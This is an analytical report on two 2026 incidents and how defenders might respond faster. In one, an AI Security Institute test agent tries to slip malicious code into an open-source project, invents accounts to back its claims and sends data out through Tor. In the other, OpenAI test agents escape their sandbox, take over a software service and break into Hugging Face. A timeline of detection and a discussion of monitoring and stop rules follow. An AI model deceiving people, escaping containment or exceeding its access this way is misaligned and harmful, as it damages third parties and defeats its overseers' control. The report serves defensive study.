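Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was the first person known to have raised the alarm when the AI agent in the AI Security Institute's July test tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. He noticed the code while looking for projects to contribute to, Reuters (2026) reports, and posted a warning on the project's page. The agent insisted that the code was harmless, and a second account, also created by the agent, supported that claim.

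Demir thought he was arguing with people. The replies, he told Reuters, "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he then ran the code in an isolated environment and had the chatbot Claude help him evaluate it. He stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the code.

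Demir, who wasn't the agent's target, could see the attempt because open-source projects discuss their changes in public. A bystander couldn't have seen it in a private conversation. His doubts also suggest that the reporting rate depends on more than the people an AI approaches. A person who suspects something may keep quiet if others seem to disagree, and an AI can invent people to voice that disagreement.

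The warning protected one project but didn't alert AISI, the institute running the agent. AISI found out on 28 July, up to three days after the activity began, because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff controlled the machines, so they were able to end every run of the test within an hour of the alert. According to DHInsights, the agent stopped trying to manipulate people only when it reached its limit on how much text it could process, so the shutdown may not have been what ended the deception.

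SC Media reports that GitHub, which hosts the project, had also suspended one of the agent's accounts after it created several malicious repositories. The agent appealed and also used other accounts. Blocking an account is evidently much easier than recognising the campaign behind it. AISI is now searching about 40,000 earlier test runs for similar behaviour it may have missed.

### An attack that two companies investigated separately

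The timing of the other incident is better documented. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Its agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they gained it through a service that supplied them with software. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find material there that would help with their tasks.

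The agents recruited one another but no people. *Agency and Agents* (Mollick, 2026) describes one agent urging a reluctant one to join a risky experiment for the benefit of hundreds of others. Because the agents recruited no people, the case provides no evidence about how soon people report an approach, but it shows how long recognition can take after the first signs. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

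| Date in 2026 | What somebody noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the software service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
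| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The companies compared evidence and found that they were probably investigating the same attack |

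OpenAI recognised that its own agents were probably responsible nine days after the intrusion began and 23 days after the alert on 27 June. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Responders had worked out in June that agents were using the message board and moving through the network, but in early July the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board or see why it mattered. This fits Grabo's rule that a warning doesn't exist until it reaches the policymaker.

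Each company also had information the other lacked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by autonomous AI agents, but the company didn't know whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.) The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face had found that name by 17 July, a short exchange of technical details could have revealed the connection then.

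Hugging Face did better at recognising the attack itself. According to SecurityBrief UK, the intrusion was exposed by the company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals and look for connections between them. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Mollick adds that many of the agents had already stopped running at about the same time, possibly because they had used up their computing budgets. As in the AISI case, limits that existed for other reasons may have helped the defenders.

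OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the family of models mainly responsible, but they later found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July. So a company that owned all the computers needed nine days to switch off one family of models completely. A response time of 14 days therefore looks fairly short for a campaign that runs on unknown machines and whose human helpers defenders must also find.

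Outside experts have not checked most of this timeline. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the June alert and the days it took to link the two investigations.

### What would give defenders more time

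In the phishing experiment, employees who saw no warning on the simulated emails did something dangerous 2,994 times. The number was 998 with a short, general warning on each email and 893 with a longer one that listed reasons for suspicion. The difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant. If this carries over to recruitment, platforms could use general warnings before anyone fully understood a campaign, which would save time when recognition is slow.

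However, these warnings appeared on the suspicious message itself, as people decided how to respond. A platform could do something similar only if it could tell which messages needed a warning. Advice given at other times may be less useful. Half of the employees who fell for a simulated phishing email saw a web page explaining their mistake, and they later fell for more of these emails than those who didn't see it. Many who remembered the page said it made them feel safe. Ukraine's campaign of posters, videos and school lessons may work better, but the number of reports can't show whether it makes people harder to recruit.

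In the model, scattered evidence delayed recognition from hours to days. A shared place to send reports would help. Ukraine's chatbot provides one, and the security service promises confidentiality, according to 112.ua's *SBU created a chatbot to counter Russian special services*. That promise should encourage reports from people who are afraid or ashamed. But if a channel is easy to use, a hostile AI could easily flood it with thousands of false reports.

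Ukraine's service for reporting Russian troop movements requires people to log in through a government app. A minister credited the login with keeping out Russian hoaxes and said the information is depersonalised afterwards, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainians actively helping Army via enemy spotting chatbot*. Even with that protection, someone who has already taken money from a recruiter might not want to identify themselves to the state. Defenders would probably have to choose between more reports and more reliable ones.

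More reports help only if authorities respond quickly. In 2026, Ukraine's security service recorded over 300 sabotage and terrorist incidents, according to Most (2026). The service and the police uncovered 249 of them but prevented only 84, at most 28% of all recorded incidents. It is unclear whether the main problem was missing reports or slow action, because the figures don't include how many incidents were reported in advance. But Ukraine still learned about most of the incidents too late to prevent them, despite having a large reporting system, public awareness and a strong motive.

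AI companies and platforms could detect a campaign before people complain, but this requires software to read private conversations. The classifier in the example above wrongly flagged 100,000 conversations a day. If staff read even 1% of those, they would read 1,000 innocent people's conversations a day. Many would involve somebody organising a strike, a protest or a religious group, because recruiting for a lawful cause can look much like recruiting for a harmful one. Counting flags without opening the conversations would protect privacy better and still reveal a sudden, very large campaign, but it would do little to detect a small one.

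Companies could also share technical details, such as the accounts and servers behind an attack, without sharing what their users write. Evidence of this kind linked the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigations. AISI recommends that British organisations join Early Warning, a free service from the National Cyber Security Centre. Such sharing is less useful when the only trace of an attack is what one person said to another.

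Deciding in advance how to respond could save the most time, since in the model, halving the response time doubled the size of campaign that defenders could stop. If OpenAI had required any test to stop when agents started exchanging messages outside their sandboxes, the alert on 27 June would have stopped that test two weeks before the intrusion. But nobody outside the company knows how many harmless alerts would have triggered the same rule, and staff whose work is stopped for no reason every week will press for exceptions.

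A false alarm would do far more harm if the rule suspended a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. Defenders could reserve suspension for strong evidence and prepare milder steps, such as limiting how many strangers a new account can contact in a day, for weaker evidence. The limit would slow a mass campaign while people were still arguing about whether it was real. It would also slow charities, salespeople and others with a good reason to write to many strangers, and it wouldn't hinder an AI that only needed to reach a few.
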